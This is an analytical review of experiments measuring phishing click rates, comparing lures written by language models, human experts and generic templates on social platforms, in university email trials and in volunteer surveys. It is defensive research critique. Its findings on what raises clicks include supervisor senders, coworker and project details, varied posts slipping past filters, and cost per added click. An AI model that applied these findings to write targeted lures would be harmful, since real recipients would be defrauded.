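Bossetta tested only one of the four conditions in the two-by-two design, machine-written personalised messages. SNAP_R's pilot tested the same condition, and the contest added something close to a generic human-written message, but without random assignment. Neither experiment randomly assigned some users to receive generic messages, so neither shows how many of the people who clicked would also have clicked on a generic message.

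This is a serious possibility in Bossetta's study. Everyone saw the same picture and headline with the link, and only the generated sentence above them varied. Some people may have clicked because they expected breaking news from the headline, a week or two before an election. A comparison group shown the same headline with a generic sentence would have tested this.

To distinguish 20% from 10% with 80% power, Bossetta would have needed about 200 people in each arm, nearly three times as many users as he reached.

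*Phishing through social bots on Twitter* (2016) describes another Twitter experiment, whose results are even harder to compare with others. Eight bots each posted about one subject for four weeks and followed people who shared that interest. In the final two weeks, 437 users "could have been phished", and 33 of them had visited the researchers' website through an organisation's network. Because the bots posted publicly, the number of recipients is unclear, so a success rate can't be calculated reliably. The experiment suggests that an attacker can reach hundreds of people by appealing to a shared interest, without writing a separate message to each one, which might make this approach a strong alternative to individual tailoring.

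SNAP_R and Bossetta's test do show that users were vulnerable. Roughly a fifth to a third of those selected clicked on a link from an unfamiliar account, even though crude software had written the text. Fluent writing was evidently not necessary to get clicks on Twitter in those years. The tests cannot show whether a modern language model would do far better, or whether the wording of a short post hardly matters compared with its topic, timing and headline.

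### Facebook against email

Two German studies did include a comparison, between Facebook and email. People wrote the lures, so the studies provide no direct evidence about AI. They still show how misleading a comparison without random assignment can be, and they offer a hint about personalisation.

Benenson, Hintz and colleagues (2014), in *Susceptibility to URL-based Internet Attacks*, sent 398 people a link from a stranger by one channel or the other. Email did significantly better, which surprised them. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, repeated the test on 1,255 people and found the opposite:

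| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| When it ran | Summer 2013 | January 2014 |
| Click rate on Facebook, messages sent | 38% of 240 | 42.5% of 280 |
| Click rate by email, messages sent | 56% of 158 | 20% of 975 |
| Greeting | Recipient's first name | No name |
| Share of men | 61% | 28% |

In both studies the message offered photos from a recent party. In the second, the recipients were mostly students who had signed up for what they thought was a survey of internet habits. Unlike the Twitter users, they had agreed to take part in research, but they did not expect a phishing message. The link led to a page that denied access, and the researchers removed visits by Facebook's and Google's bots from their server logs before counting clicks.

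Email was ahead of Facebook by 18 points (±10) in the first study and behind by about 23 (±6) in the second. Both results are highly significant, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the contradiction. The second study did not randomly assign participants to a channel. The researchers recruited the email group through their own university's mailing list and the Facebook group through student groups at several universities. The groups may have differed in how well their members knew each other, how much they trusted their inbox or how they spent New Year's Eve. More participants would have narrowed the margin of error but would not have removed any such differences.

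The Facebook click rate barely changed between the studies, while the email rate fell by almost two-thirds. Benenson and colleagues suspected that the greeting explained the difference, since only the first study's messages addressed people by name. Email users had heard for years that real messages, unlike scams, would do this. On Facebook everyone can see everyone's name, so using it does not suggest that the sender knows the recipient.

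If they are right, the same personalisation added around 36 points by email and nothing on Facebook. They admitted that they had no evidence for this explanation beyond the pattern itself, and the two studies also differed in season, wording and the proportion of men. Still, the idea is plausible for social platforms in general. A lure that mentions what anyone can read on a profile may gain little there, so a study of email could overstate the effect of personalisation on these platforms.

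The researchers randomised some features of the Facebook messages. Recipients who got a friend request from the sender clicked 48% of the time, compared with 38% of those who didn't. The click rate was 39% when the sender's profile was filled with photos and posts and 46% when it was almost empty. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the first came close. Because these features were randomised, any difference between the groups must come from either chance or the feature itself, which isn't true of the comparison between channels.

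The researchers also asked people why they had clicked. Of the 117 who gave a reason, 34% mentioned curiosity, 27% said the message fitted their situation and 16% thought they might know the sender. Some had been to a party and were waiting for photos. So a generic message can feel personal by chance if it describes a common experience. This is one reason why a generic arm may do better than researchers expect, and why a fair test of tailoring needs a good generic message.

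These explanations may be incomplete. Server logs recorded clicks by 25% of all participants, but only 16% of survey respondents said they had clicked. Some of the clickers probably forgot, did not want to admit it or skipped the survey.

### No known platform test of a language model

No published experiment seems to have sent phishing messages written by a modern language model to unsuspecting users of a social platform and counted the clicks. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) narrowed about 10,400 search results to 56 core studies of phishing generated by language models, including some from 2026. They list the channel each study covers, and none is a social platform. Most of the studies concern email, and others cover text messages, phone calls, QR codes or extended conversations.

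Such an experiment could exist without appearing on their list. They searched mainly for work on phishing content, so they might have missed an experiment framed as research on bots or political persuasion. Companies, and academics whose accounts a platform closed early, may also have run tests without publishing them.

Several recent studies resemble these experiments in some respects. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) simulates phishing posts on a social platform, but a language model plays both attacker and recipient. Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns* describes research that used five language models and the public activity of 200 Instagram users to generate about 18,000 phishing emails. Instagram served only as a source of information about the users.

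*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examined romance scams, in which a fraudster builds trust before asking for money. Participants talked for seven days with a language model and with human operators, without knowing that one partner was an AI. They trusted the AI significantly more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The Twitter experiments lack this direct comparison between AI and people. However, the participants had joined a study that involved chatting with a stranger, which gave them a reason to keep talking that platform users do not have. The study also measured trust built over a week, while a click on a single message from an unknown account may depend on different factors.

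The university trial by Czybik and colleagues did test a language model on people who did not expect a lure, but by email.

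## Trials inside organisations

The most complete test of AI personalisation so far took place at TU Braunschweig, a German technical university. Czybik and colleagues sent one phishing email to each of 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. They had found public information online about 4,010 of these employees but none about the other 3,731, who could therefore only receive generic emails.

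Of the 4,010 recipients, 100 chosen at random got a personalised email written by hand, and another 600 chosen at random got a generic one. The remaining 3,310 got an email that language models had personalised without human help. Those in the generic group were randomly assigned either a survey invitation written by AI or a password notice that a person had adapted from the university's earlier training exercises.

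The university's administration and staff council insisted on a warning, so a week before the first lure all staff received an announcement of phishing training. It explained how to spot suspicious emails and told staff to delete them, but did not give the dates. The lures then went out over two weeks, and by arrangement the university's spam filter let them all through. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise, so the trial measured clicks but not what people would have done next.

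| | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks ÷ sent | Clicks ÷ delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalisation with a language model almost triples the click rate. The gap between 10% and 4% is far too large to be due to chance in groups of this size, but not all of it comes from personalisation.

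### Who received the generic emails

About 86% of the people who got a generic email had no public information about them online, while everyone who got a personalised email had some. The headline ratio therefore compares different populations as well as different kinds of email.

These populations seem to behave differently. When both received generic emails, people with public information clicked on 5.9% of those delivered, and people without it clicked on 3.6%. Unused accounts may partly explain this. About 17% of the emails to people without public information never arrived, which suggests that many of the addresses were dead, and some of the mailboxes that still accepted email may have been unread.

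Czybik and colleagues had foreseen this problem, which is why they set aside 600 people with public information to receive generic emails. Their headline figures pool these 600 with everyone else, but an appendix to the January 2026 version gives the separate counts. In the next table, the ratios show how many times higher the click rate was for AI-personalised emails, with 95% intervals in brackets:

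| Generic email, people with public information | Clicks | Ratio, messages sent | Ratio, messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| By AI | 18 of 300 sent, 264 delivered | 1.66 (1.05–2.63) | 1.52 (0.96–2.41) |
| By a person | 14 of 300 sent, 283 delivered | 2.14 (1.27–3.60) | 2.10 (1.25–3.53) |
| Both together | 32 of 600 sent, 547 delivered | 1.87 (1.31–2.66) | 1.78 (1.25–2.52) |

Personalisation probably made the emails about 1.5 to 2 times as effective, rather than nearly 3 times. The success rate per message sent was 4.6 ± 2.1 percentage points higher for AI-personalised emails than for the two generic ones combined.

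The intervals are wide for a trial of this size. To get the interval for a ratio, the usual method divides and multiplies it by

*k* = exp( 1.96 × √[ 1/*x*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*x*₂ − 1/*n*₂ ] )

where *x* is the number of clicks in each arm, *n* the number of people, and exp the exponential function. For the two kinds of AI email, counting messages sent, this gives

*k* = exp( 1.96 × √[ 0.0030 − 0.0003 + 0.0556 − 0.0033 ] ) = 1.58

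Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 0.0556, which is 1 divided by the 18 clicks on the AI's generic email. Sending personalised emails to another 10,000 people would hardly have narrowed the interval, but moving a thousand people with public information from the personalised arm to the generic arms would have narrowed it a great deal.

The comparison between the two kinds of AI email is the cleanest test of AI personalisation, since a language model wrote both. It is also the least certain result, because the interval just excludes 1 when calculated from messages sent but just includes it when calculated from messages delivered.

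Rates here are better calculated from messages sent than from messages delivered. People were randomly assigned to their emails, so each group should have had about the same share of dead addresses. But 12% of the AI's generic emails failed to arrive, compared with 4% of the personalised ones, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Something about the message, the sender or the day probably affected delivery. If so, comparing only the emails that arrived would undo the randomisation.

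### Two published ratios, 2.74 and 2.4

The reported click rates also use different denominators. Czybik and colleagues say they count delivered emails, and they do for the generic rates of 3.7% and 4.1%. But their 10.0% rate for AI-personalised emails is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent, and one of their tables lists all 3,310 as delivered. Dividing by delivered emails gives 10.4%. The error slightly understates the effect, but it matters much less than the difference between the populations.

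They do not show how they calculated 2.74. It matches the click rate for all personalised emails (354 of 3,276 delivered) divided by the rate for all generic ones (144 of 3,653). If that is the calculation, it includes the 24 clicks on hand-written emails, and leaving those out lowers the ratio to 2.6.

*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, gives 2.4 instead, under a headline that rounds the effect up to three. Dividing the 10.0% for AI-personalised emails by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email gives 2.4. The paper uses the same number for a different comparison, the advantage of hand-written personalised emails over AI-personalised ones (24.2% divided by 10.0%).

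None of these ratios corrects for who received the generic emails. The paper nevertheless describes 2.74 as the increase "for users with public information", although its appendix supports a lower figure only for that group. Czybik and colleagues repeat the 2.74 in the final version, which they presented at USENIX Security in August 2026.

### More information online, fewer clicks

The researchers divided the people with public information into three equal groups by how much the models had found to say about them. They expected the AI to do best with the most material. It did worst, as these rates for delivered emails show:

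| Amount of public information | Personalised by AI | Generic, both kinds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 7.2 ± 3.8 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 5.4 ± 4.1 |
| High | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 0.9 ± 3.6 |

Personalisation made no detectable difference for the people with the most information. General wariness does not seem to explain this, because they clicked on generic emails exactly as often as the people with the least information. However, this evidence is weak, since each group clicked only 10 times.

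Czybik and colleagues attribute this result to how the models handled long inputs. When given a few facts, a model repeated them in a short, concrete email, but when given many, it paraphrased them and became more general. The researchers measured this by comparing the most common words in each person's profile with those in the resulting email. The overlap was a tenth or less for 70% of the emails in the high group, compared with 65% in the low group and 62% in the medium group.

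That is a small difference to account for a halving of the click rate. Another of their measures, the share of a profile's words that reappear in the email, was nearly the same across the groups, with a median of 17% in the high group and 18% in the other two. Because the high group's profiles were longer, its emails probably reused more words from them, and so may have contained more personal detail than the other groups' emails.

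The people may also have differed in a way that the generic emails could not reveal. Those with long public profiles are presumably often established academics, who get many unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations. The AI's emails were mostly invitations of this kind, while the generic ones concerned a survey and a password. Someone could be wary of such invitations but no better than anyone else at spotting a false password notice. A follow-up could test this by giving the model only a short extract of each profile for half of the high group. If that half clicked more often than the other half, the group's low click rate would be due to the emails rather than to the people.

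More tailoring may not always make phishing more effective. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, describes a simulated phishing campaign inside a professional services firm. Emails that AI had tailored to the organisation got more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual, perhaps because too much personal detail makes people suspicious. The thesis also reports that AI-personalised emails outperformed generic ones, but the generic results came from past campaigns. Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email* had announced a randomised generic arm, which would have provided stronger evidence.

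In the survey by Francia and colleagues, by contrast, stated willingness to click rose with each added layer of workplace detail. Participants knew they were judging simulated phishing, and the researchers chose which details to add, whereas in Braunschweig the amount of detail depended on who the person was.

### One expert and a cheap machine

Among delivered emails, the hand-written personalised ones had a click rate 14 percentage points higher than the AI's, plus or minus 8.5. Personalisation also seems to have helped the human writer much more than the AI. Among messages sent to people with public information, it added 19 points to the human writer's click rate and 4 to the AI's. That 15-point difference is well outside its margin of error of 9 points, even with only 100 hand-written emails.

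One senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote all 100 human-written emails, using the same information as the models and spending no more than seven minutes on each. Czybik and colleagues treat the 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models might achieve. This seems unjustified, because the same expert might have done better with an hour for each email, and a future model could outperform a person.

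The AI side of the comparison is also a low estimate. The researchers used open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, both to protect the staff's privacy and to maintain the secrecy a real attacker would want. In a small side test with people who had consented, ChatGPT summarised public information better than these models did.

The generic emails weaken the comparison in the other direction because they differed from the personalised ones in topic as well as tailoring. Some of the measured effect may have arisen because academics care more about a conference than about a password. The university's earlier exercises suggest how much the choice of generic email matters. In 2024, two generic lures had success rates of 5.3% among scientific staff and 7.0% among other staff. The AI's personalised emails achieved only 1.5 times the 7.0% rate, though the years and the recipients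 differ.

The cost estimate of three cents per email covers $20 for web searches and about $100 for 50 hours of computing, which produced 4,010 emails. The same paper also gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or four and a half cents each. The cost estimate excludes the time the researchers spent reading every email before sending it and removing four with inappropriate content.

Even so, the AI is much cheaper for each click that tailoring adds. Its emails cost three cents each and bring 4.6 extra clicks per hundred, so each extra click costs about 65 cents. A human writer spends seven minutes on each email, which costs $3.50 if the writer's time is worth $30 an hour. Those emails bring 19 extra clicks per hundred, so each extra click costs about $18.

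### When only the writer changes

Other large trials have compared lures written by AI with lures written by a person, with neither tailored to the recipient. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, did this with 9,129 employees of a large American public university. In lateral phishing, the lure comes from an account inside the organisation, as if an attacker had taken over a colleague's. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails, one per scenario, from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the human versions to match the AI's in sender, subject and urgency.

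| Scenario | Written by a person | Written by AI | AI minus person, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | −0.3 ± 2.9 |
| Notice about a coming event | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | +3.7 ± 2.0 |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | +0.4 ± 1.5 |
| All three | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) | +1.2 ± 1.3 |

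This trial is large enough to show that the AI matched a skilled writer, rather than merely failing to find a difference. The supervisor and job-offer emails both pass an equivalence test if a gap of three points counts as negligible. The AI did better with the event notice. One of the paper's tables marks the AI's overall lead in clicks as significant, but the test statistic is 1.84, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

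However, each scenario had only one human-written email and one AI-written email. The result for the event notice may apply to AI writing in general, or it may only show that one email was better than the other.

The scenario affected click rates far more than the choice of writer did. People clicked on 21.5% of the supervisor emails and 4.7% of the job offers, a gap of 17 percentage points, while the choice of writer made a difference of about one point. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor email then entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter for the job offer, so ten times as many recipients entered data in response to the supervisor email.

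Bethany and colleagues used the same text for everyone in a given arm, but the supervisor email still relied on knowing who each recipient's supervisor was, which an attacker can look up in a public staff directory. Choosing the right sender is a form of personalisation. It takes no writing skill, and in this trial it seems to have helped more than anything a language model added. The scenarios also differed in topic, so the choice of sender can't explain all of the 17-point difference.

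*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial across organisations of different sizes, which also covered phishing by QR code. According to Czybik and colleagues, the trial had 36,699 participants, click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the AI-written emails sometimes outperformed conventional ones. In Braunschweig, the AI's generic email had a click rate of 3.7%. Differences between organisations, lures and conditions can thus change click rates eightfold, even when a language model writes the emails in both trials.

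### What the warning did to the numbers

Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound, because the staff knew an exercise was coming. They cite *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019), which measured the effect of preparation on 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. Some employees got three emails explaining phishing, some got a practice lure the ministry revealed as fake the same day, some got both, and a control group got neither. Forty days after the practice lure, all four groups received a new lure.

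About a third of the control group clicked and 22% entered a password. The explanatory emails lowered the click rate by 7 percentage points and the practice lure lowered it by 9. The share who entered a password fell to 16% with the explanations, 14% with the practice lure and 13% with both, so combining them added little. The researchers did not record what people typed, so some of these passwords may have been fake.

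Baillon and colleagues randomised 184 whole office units to limit spillover between groups. After the practice lure, however, one division posted a notice that it had been a fake, which the control group there could also read. Excluding that division raises the estimated effect of the practice lure on clicks from 8 points to 12.

These results support the claim that unwarned staff in Braunschweig would have clicked more, but not BIFOLD's further claim that the true effect of personalisation is probably larger. If the warning cut all clicks by about a fifth, as the explanatory emails did at the ministry, the click rate without it would have been about 13% instead of 10.4% for delivered AI-personalised emails, and about 7.4% instead of 5.9% for generic emails to people with public information. The difference would have grown by roughly one percentage point, but the ratio would have stayed at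 1.8.

The ratio could even have been smaller without the warning. Advice on phishing tends to describe generic lures, so it may protect people against false password notices but do little against a plausible invitation that mentions their work. If so, the warning inflated the advantage of personalisation. The lures at the ministry were all generic, so they cannot show whether warnings help less against personalised ones. To test this, a trial would have to withhold the warning from a random half of each arm.

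### From a staff inbox to a social platform

The comparison among people with public information is the part of the Braunschweig trial that applies best to platforms, because users who have posted nothing are not targets for tailoring. The low cost should also carry over, since generating a short post takes less computing than generating an email. The ratio of 1.5 to 2 is less certain to carry over, because personal details may have helped lures less on Facebook than by email in the German studies.

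People also have more reason to trust and obey a sender at work than a stranger online. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 34 of the 463 people who entered data answered a questionnaire. They rated the internal address as the strongest reason for trusting the email, at 4.8 out of 5, and some felt pressure to do what a supervisor seemed to want. A post from an unknown account creates no such pressure, so the 21% click rate for supervisor emails is a poor guide to click rates on social platforms. The nearest equivalent there would be a message from a friend's hijacked account, which the Twitter experiments did not test.

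Another difference is that both university trials bypassed filters, so their click rates show how people respond without working defences. This may have mattered little in Braunschweig, where the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues exposed to it. But they note that the reused sender names would have given the campaign away to anyone looking for a pattern. A platform can look for such patterns across everything an account posts. Identical generic posts are probably easier to catch than varied ones, so AI tailoring could raise the number of clicks per message sent by helping messages avoid detection, without making them more persuasive.

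Needing an employer's permission affects what the lures say. At the American university, a committee of more than eight people, including legal and human resources staff, reviewed the emails before they went out. In Braunschweig the researchers removed anything offensive by hand. Such checks helped make the trials ethically acceptable, but they also kept the AI's worst failures out of the results. Bossetta's text generator, whose output was not checked, sent an insulting message to at least one recipient. The click rate of an automated system on a platform would reflect such mistakes.

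Finally, both universities train their staff regularly, whereas no employer trains a platform's users as a group. Many users will have had training at work, but that training was about email. They may click more readily than university staff on messages of every kind, as the click rates of roughly 20% to 30% for crude posts on Twitter suggest. If the click rate for generic messages is already high, personalisation cannot multiply it by as much.

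## Studies of volunteers, ratings and stated intentions

Volunteers can agree to things that an employer would rarely allow, such as letting researchers collect facts about them, use those facts to write them a message, and then ask why it did or did not work. Some of these studies send real emails and count clicks, while others show people messages and ask what they would do.

### Four emails and 101 people

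The often-quoted figure that 54% of people click on AI-written spear phishing comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. They first posted it in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists and randomly assigned them to four groups.

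In two groups, an AI tool searched the web for facts about each person, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them to write an individual email. For one of these groups, two researchers checked the emails first and edited the text of about half. Another group got an email that the researchers, who included phishing experts, wrote by hand. The control group got an edited piece of real spam. All the links were harmless, and the click rates here count messages sent:

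| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Written by AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Written by AI, checked by people | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The paper gives percentages, and these counts are the whole numbers that produce them. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small groups.

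Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI performed "on par" with the experts. The two rates are almost identical, but the interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points worse for AI to 26 points better. An equivalence test with 25 people per group would have an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if a gap as large as about 41 points counted as negligible, which is roughly the gap between the AI emails and the spam. Showing that AI and experts are within ten points would take about 430 people per group.

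The result is therefore compatible with the Braunschweig trial, in which Czybik and colleagues found a 14-point lead for hand-written emails (24.2% against 10.0%). The smaller study also favoured AI in ways the Braunschweig trial did not. Heiding and colleagues used a much stronger model, and they wrote a single email for everyone in the expert group, whereas the Braunschweig expert tailored each one.

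Another weakness of the experts' 54% is that 11 of their 24 emails mistakenly had a link that ran on over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%). The paper compares this with 54% for the whole expert group, which includes the same 11 people. Among the 13 who got the email as intended, five clicked (38%). The 34-point gap could easily be chance, since its margin of error is 37 points. But if the mistake did attract clicks, the email the experts meant to send was less effective than the AI's.

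### What the control email can and cannot show

AI outperformed the spam by 42 points, with an interval from 17 to 61, so chance is not a plausible explanation. How much of the difference came from personalisation is much less clear.

The spam advertised a workshop that charged a fee, while the expert email offered a place on a research project. Apart from the recipient's name, the expert email was the same for all 24 people, and it did as well as emails that AI had tailored to each person. One well-chosen offer may be enough for a group of only students and university staff. Most of the 42 points could then be due to the topic and the quality of the writing. Sending one group a single AI-written email that offered everyone the same project would have tested this.

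Inquirer's *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones* compares the AI's 54% success rate with the control email's 12%, but human experts also wrote an email, which did as well as the AI's.

The volunteers' explanations suggest that tailoring mattered to some of them. About 40% of those who answered in the AI groups said personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Personal details may have persuaded some people and put off others, leaving the total about the same.

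Heiding and colleagues also toned down the spam, because filters had blocked some of the versions they tried first. This was reasonable, since they wanted to measure how people react, but it means that the 12%, which they had expected to be less than 5%, applies only to generic phishing that reaches the inbox. An attacker whose generic messages mostly get blocked would gain more from AI than these rates imply.

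The cover story probably affected the results too. Volunteers signed up in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and the researchers told them to expect "targeted marketing emails" without mentioning phishing or click tracking, so an email about their own field was roughly what they had agreed to receive. This could have raised the click rate in every group, but it probably helped the tailored emails more than a badly targeted workshop advert.

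Volunteers had also stated their university and field when they signed up, which helped the tool find the right person. The tool produced accurate and sufficient profiles in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. A system that started from only a username on a social platform would probably make more mistakes.

### The profit estimate

The estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from the same paper. The calculation assumes that each generic email takes the attacker 15 minutes of labour and each expert one takes 30. At that pace, an attacker sends four generic emails an hour and almost inevitably loses money. But attackers reuse generic emails, as the experts in this study reused theirs.

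If the 15 minutes spent on the generic email are spread over 1,000 recipients, it would earn about $350 after costs and the AI emails about $1,100, using US wages and the paper's middle estimates (2.35% of clicks bring in money, $136 each time). The AI emails would still earn three times as much, before subtracting the $16,120 that the researchers estimate it costs to build the tool. But at one minute of human time each, they would take about 17 hours of work, compared with 15 minutes for the generic email. The 2.35% is a guess borrowed from legitimate online marketing, because the researchers found no credible figure for phishing.

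### An earlier study with a large human lead

In 2023 some of the same researchers had run a similar experiment with 112 volunteers. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, reported each click rate as a range:

| Email | Everyone in the group | Active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% |
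| Written by GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Written by hand, using expert rules | 69% | 79% |
| Written by GPT-4 with the expert rules | 43% | 81% |

Only 77 people answered the follow-up questions, and the researchers suspected that some of the others rarely read their email. The right-hand column excludes anyone who neither clicked nor answered. Since it keeps everyone who clicked, this can only raise the rate. In the last row the rate nearly doubles because the calculation excludes almost half of that group. The left-hand column is safer to rely on because it keeps everyone in their randomly assigned groups.

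In 2023, emails written by people had a click rate 39 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, and a year later AI and people were level. Better models probably explain part of the change, but we cannot tell how much from these data because the tests also differed in other ways. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a single text for its whole group from one short request, and the text did not name the volunteers' university. The 2024 tool researched each person separately. The emails written by people also made a different offer in 2024, and their click rate was 54%, down from at least 69%.

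The researchers had promised volunteers a gift card for taking part, and all the 2023 emails offered a gift card. Anyone who did not click got the same email again three days later. Both choices would have raised the click rates. A footer saying that the email came from a research study may have raised or lowered them, depending on whether readers found it reassuring.

### Ranking text messages on paper

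In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed 25 volunteers text-message lures on paper instead of sending them. The volunteers first filled in a questionnaire about their job, their hobbies and something they had recently posted on social media. About a month later, each came to an interview at Brigham Young University and got 12 messages, six written by GPT-4 and six by students, all from the same instructions. The volunteers ranked the messages by how likely they would be to click, then marked the point in the ranking above which they would have clicked.

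Volunteers said they would click on 28% of the AI messages and 21% of the human ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18), and the odds of a stated click could be anywhere from 15% lower to 145% higher for AI messages. The topic made a bigger difference than whether AI or a human wrote the message. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of messages about their job, 19% about a hobby and 17% about something they had posted. This matters for experiments on social platforms, where facts from someone's posts are the easiest to find but may be among the least persuasive.

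The links also put the human messages at a disadvantage. Most of the student writers left a placeholder, which the researchers replaced with a generic shortened link, while GPT-4 usually made up a full address. Ten of the 25 volunteers said that shortened links made them suspicious, so the links alone might explain a seven-point gap.

The students had 15 minutes to write up to four messages each, for course credit. The researchers then removed weak messages. The paper describes the final choice inconsistently, as a random draw from the valid messages in one passage and as the team's pick of the two most convincing in another. The second method would have favoured the human-written messages.

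When the university publicised the study in September 2026, the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) presented stated intentions as successful deceptions. It reported that AI messages "fooled people 28% of the time" and that students had sent them to the participants, but nobody had sent any messages or observed any clicks. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams, although the difference was not significant.

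The Daily Herald also wrote that AI did at least as well as people "around 80% of the time". In the paper, 80% is the estimated probability that AI has any advantage, however small. The same analysis gave a 20% chance that AI raised the odds of a click by more than half.

### Adding workplace details one layer at a time

*Engineered Persuasion*, from the same university, used a larger sample and varied only how much information the model had. Francia and colleagues recruited 180 working adults in the US. Each supplied facts about their job, then judged eight AI-written emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

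| What the model knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| + name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| + responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| + a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The odds of a stated click were 2.3 times as high at the top level of personalisation as at the bottom level, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.4. No other level clearly differed from the bottom one. A coworker's name and a shared project are the details an outsider would find hardest to get. The volunteers typed these in themselves, so the study cannot show what an attacker could achieve with public information.

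This design is efficient because each person rates several emails. A click experiment would need about 290 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 31.9% to 43.0%, and sending the same person eight lures would almost certainly reveal the experiment.

Respondents were also less likely to say they would report the more detailed emails, an effect that click counts would not capture. Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest. As a share of all answers, reporting fell from about 25% to 16%. If people behave this way at work, a tailored lure does extra damage because fewer recipients warn the security team, which then takes longer to protect everyone else.

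*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, the May 2026 study of emails based on public social media data, is closer to conditions on platforms. But it compares those emails with an archive of real phishing emails that differ in both who wrote them and how much they were tailored, so it can't separate the two effects. The archive may also be a weak baseline, because it contains only emails that somebody recognised as phishing.

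### Why a wrong detail raises suspicion

Personalisation adds claims about the reader that a generic message mostly avoids, and the reader can instantly tell when they are wrong. One participant in *Engineered Persuasion* replied to an email about lesson plans with "I don't do lesson plans". In a third of the 329 comments that Francia and colleagues collected about personal details, participants described the details as a reason for doubt, usually because they were wrong or too vague. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so many of these errors presumably came from the model filling in gaps.

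In the text-message study, some volunteers noticed that messages named colleagues who did not exist. Seventeen of the 25 said that relevance made some messages more convincing, and 17 said that irrelevance made others less convincing.

A click rate averages over these successes and failures. Suppose that a share *a* of tailored lures get their facts right, that people click on a share *t* of those and on a share *w* of the rest. The overall click rate is

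*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

If *t* is 12% and *w* is 1% (both invented), a system that is right about its targets half the time gets 6.5%. A much less persuasive system that is always right could also get 6.5%. A click experiment would give the same result for both, but the inaccurate system would improve a great deal with better research on its targets. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking people why they distrusted a message.

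The channel also matters. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 58 of the 62 comments about the channel were negative, often because the participant would have expected such a request by chat or phone. A lure that works by email might therefore fail as a message from a stranger on a social platform, even if every detail is correct.

### The gap between intention and behaviour

People who take part in a survey read every message, because that is the task. In an inbox or a feed, someone has to notice a message before they can fall for it. The chance of a click is

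chance of noticing × chance of clicking once noticed

and a survey measures only the second part, under unusually careful conditions. If a personal detail mainly helps a message stand out, surveys will underestimate its effect. If busy people skim past such details, surveys will overestimate it.

Participants also face lower stakes than real recipients, since they can't lose an account by pointing at a sheet of paper or miss a real deadline by rejecting a simulated email. Some may be embarrassed to admit that they would click, while others may say they would because the link is harmless. The Brigham Young researchers trusted their method more for comparing messages than for estimating how many people would click. *Engineered Persuasion* did not let participants ignore a message, which is probably the most common response to unwanted email.

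The stated rates of 32% to 43% are several times the 10% that AI-personalised emails achieved in Braunschweig, but the difference does not measure the gap between intention and behaviour, because the people, the messages and the facts behind the messages all differed. Self-reports can also be too low. In the second German study of Facebook and email, fewer people admitted to clicking than appeared to have clicked in the server logs.

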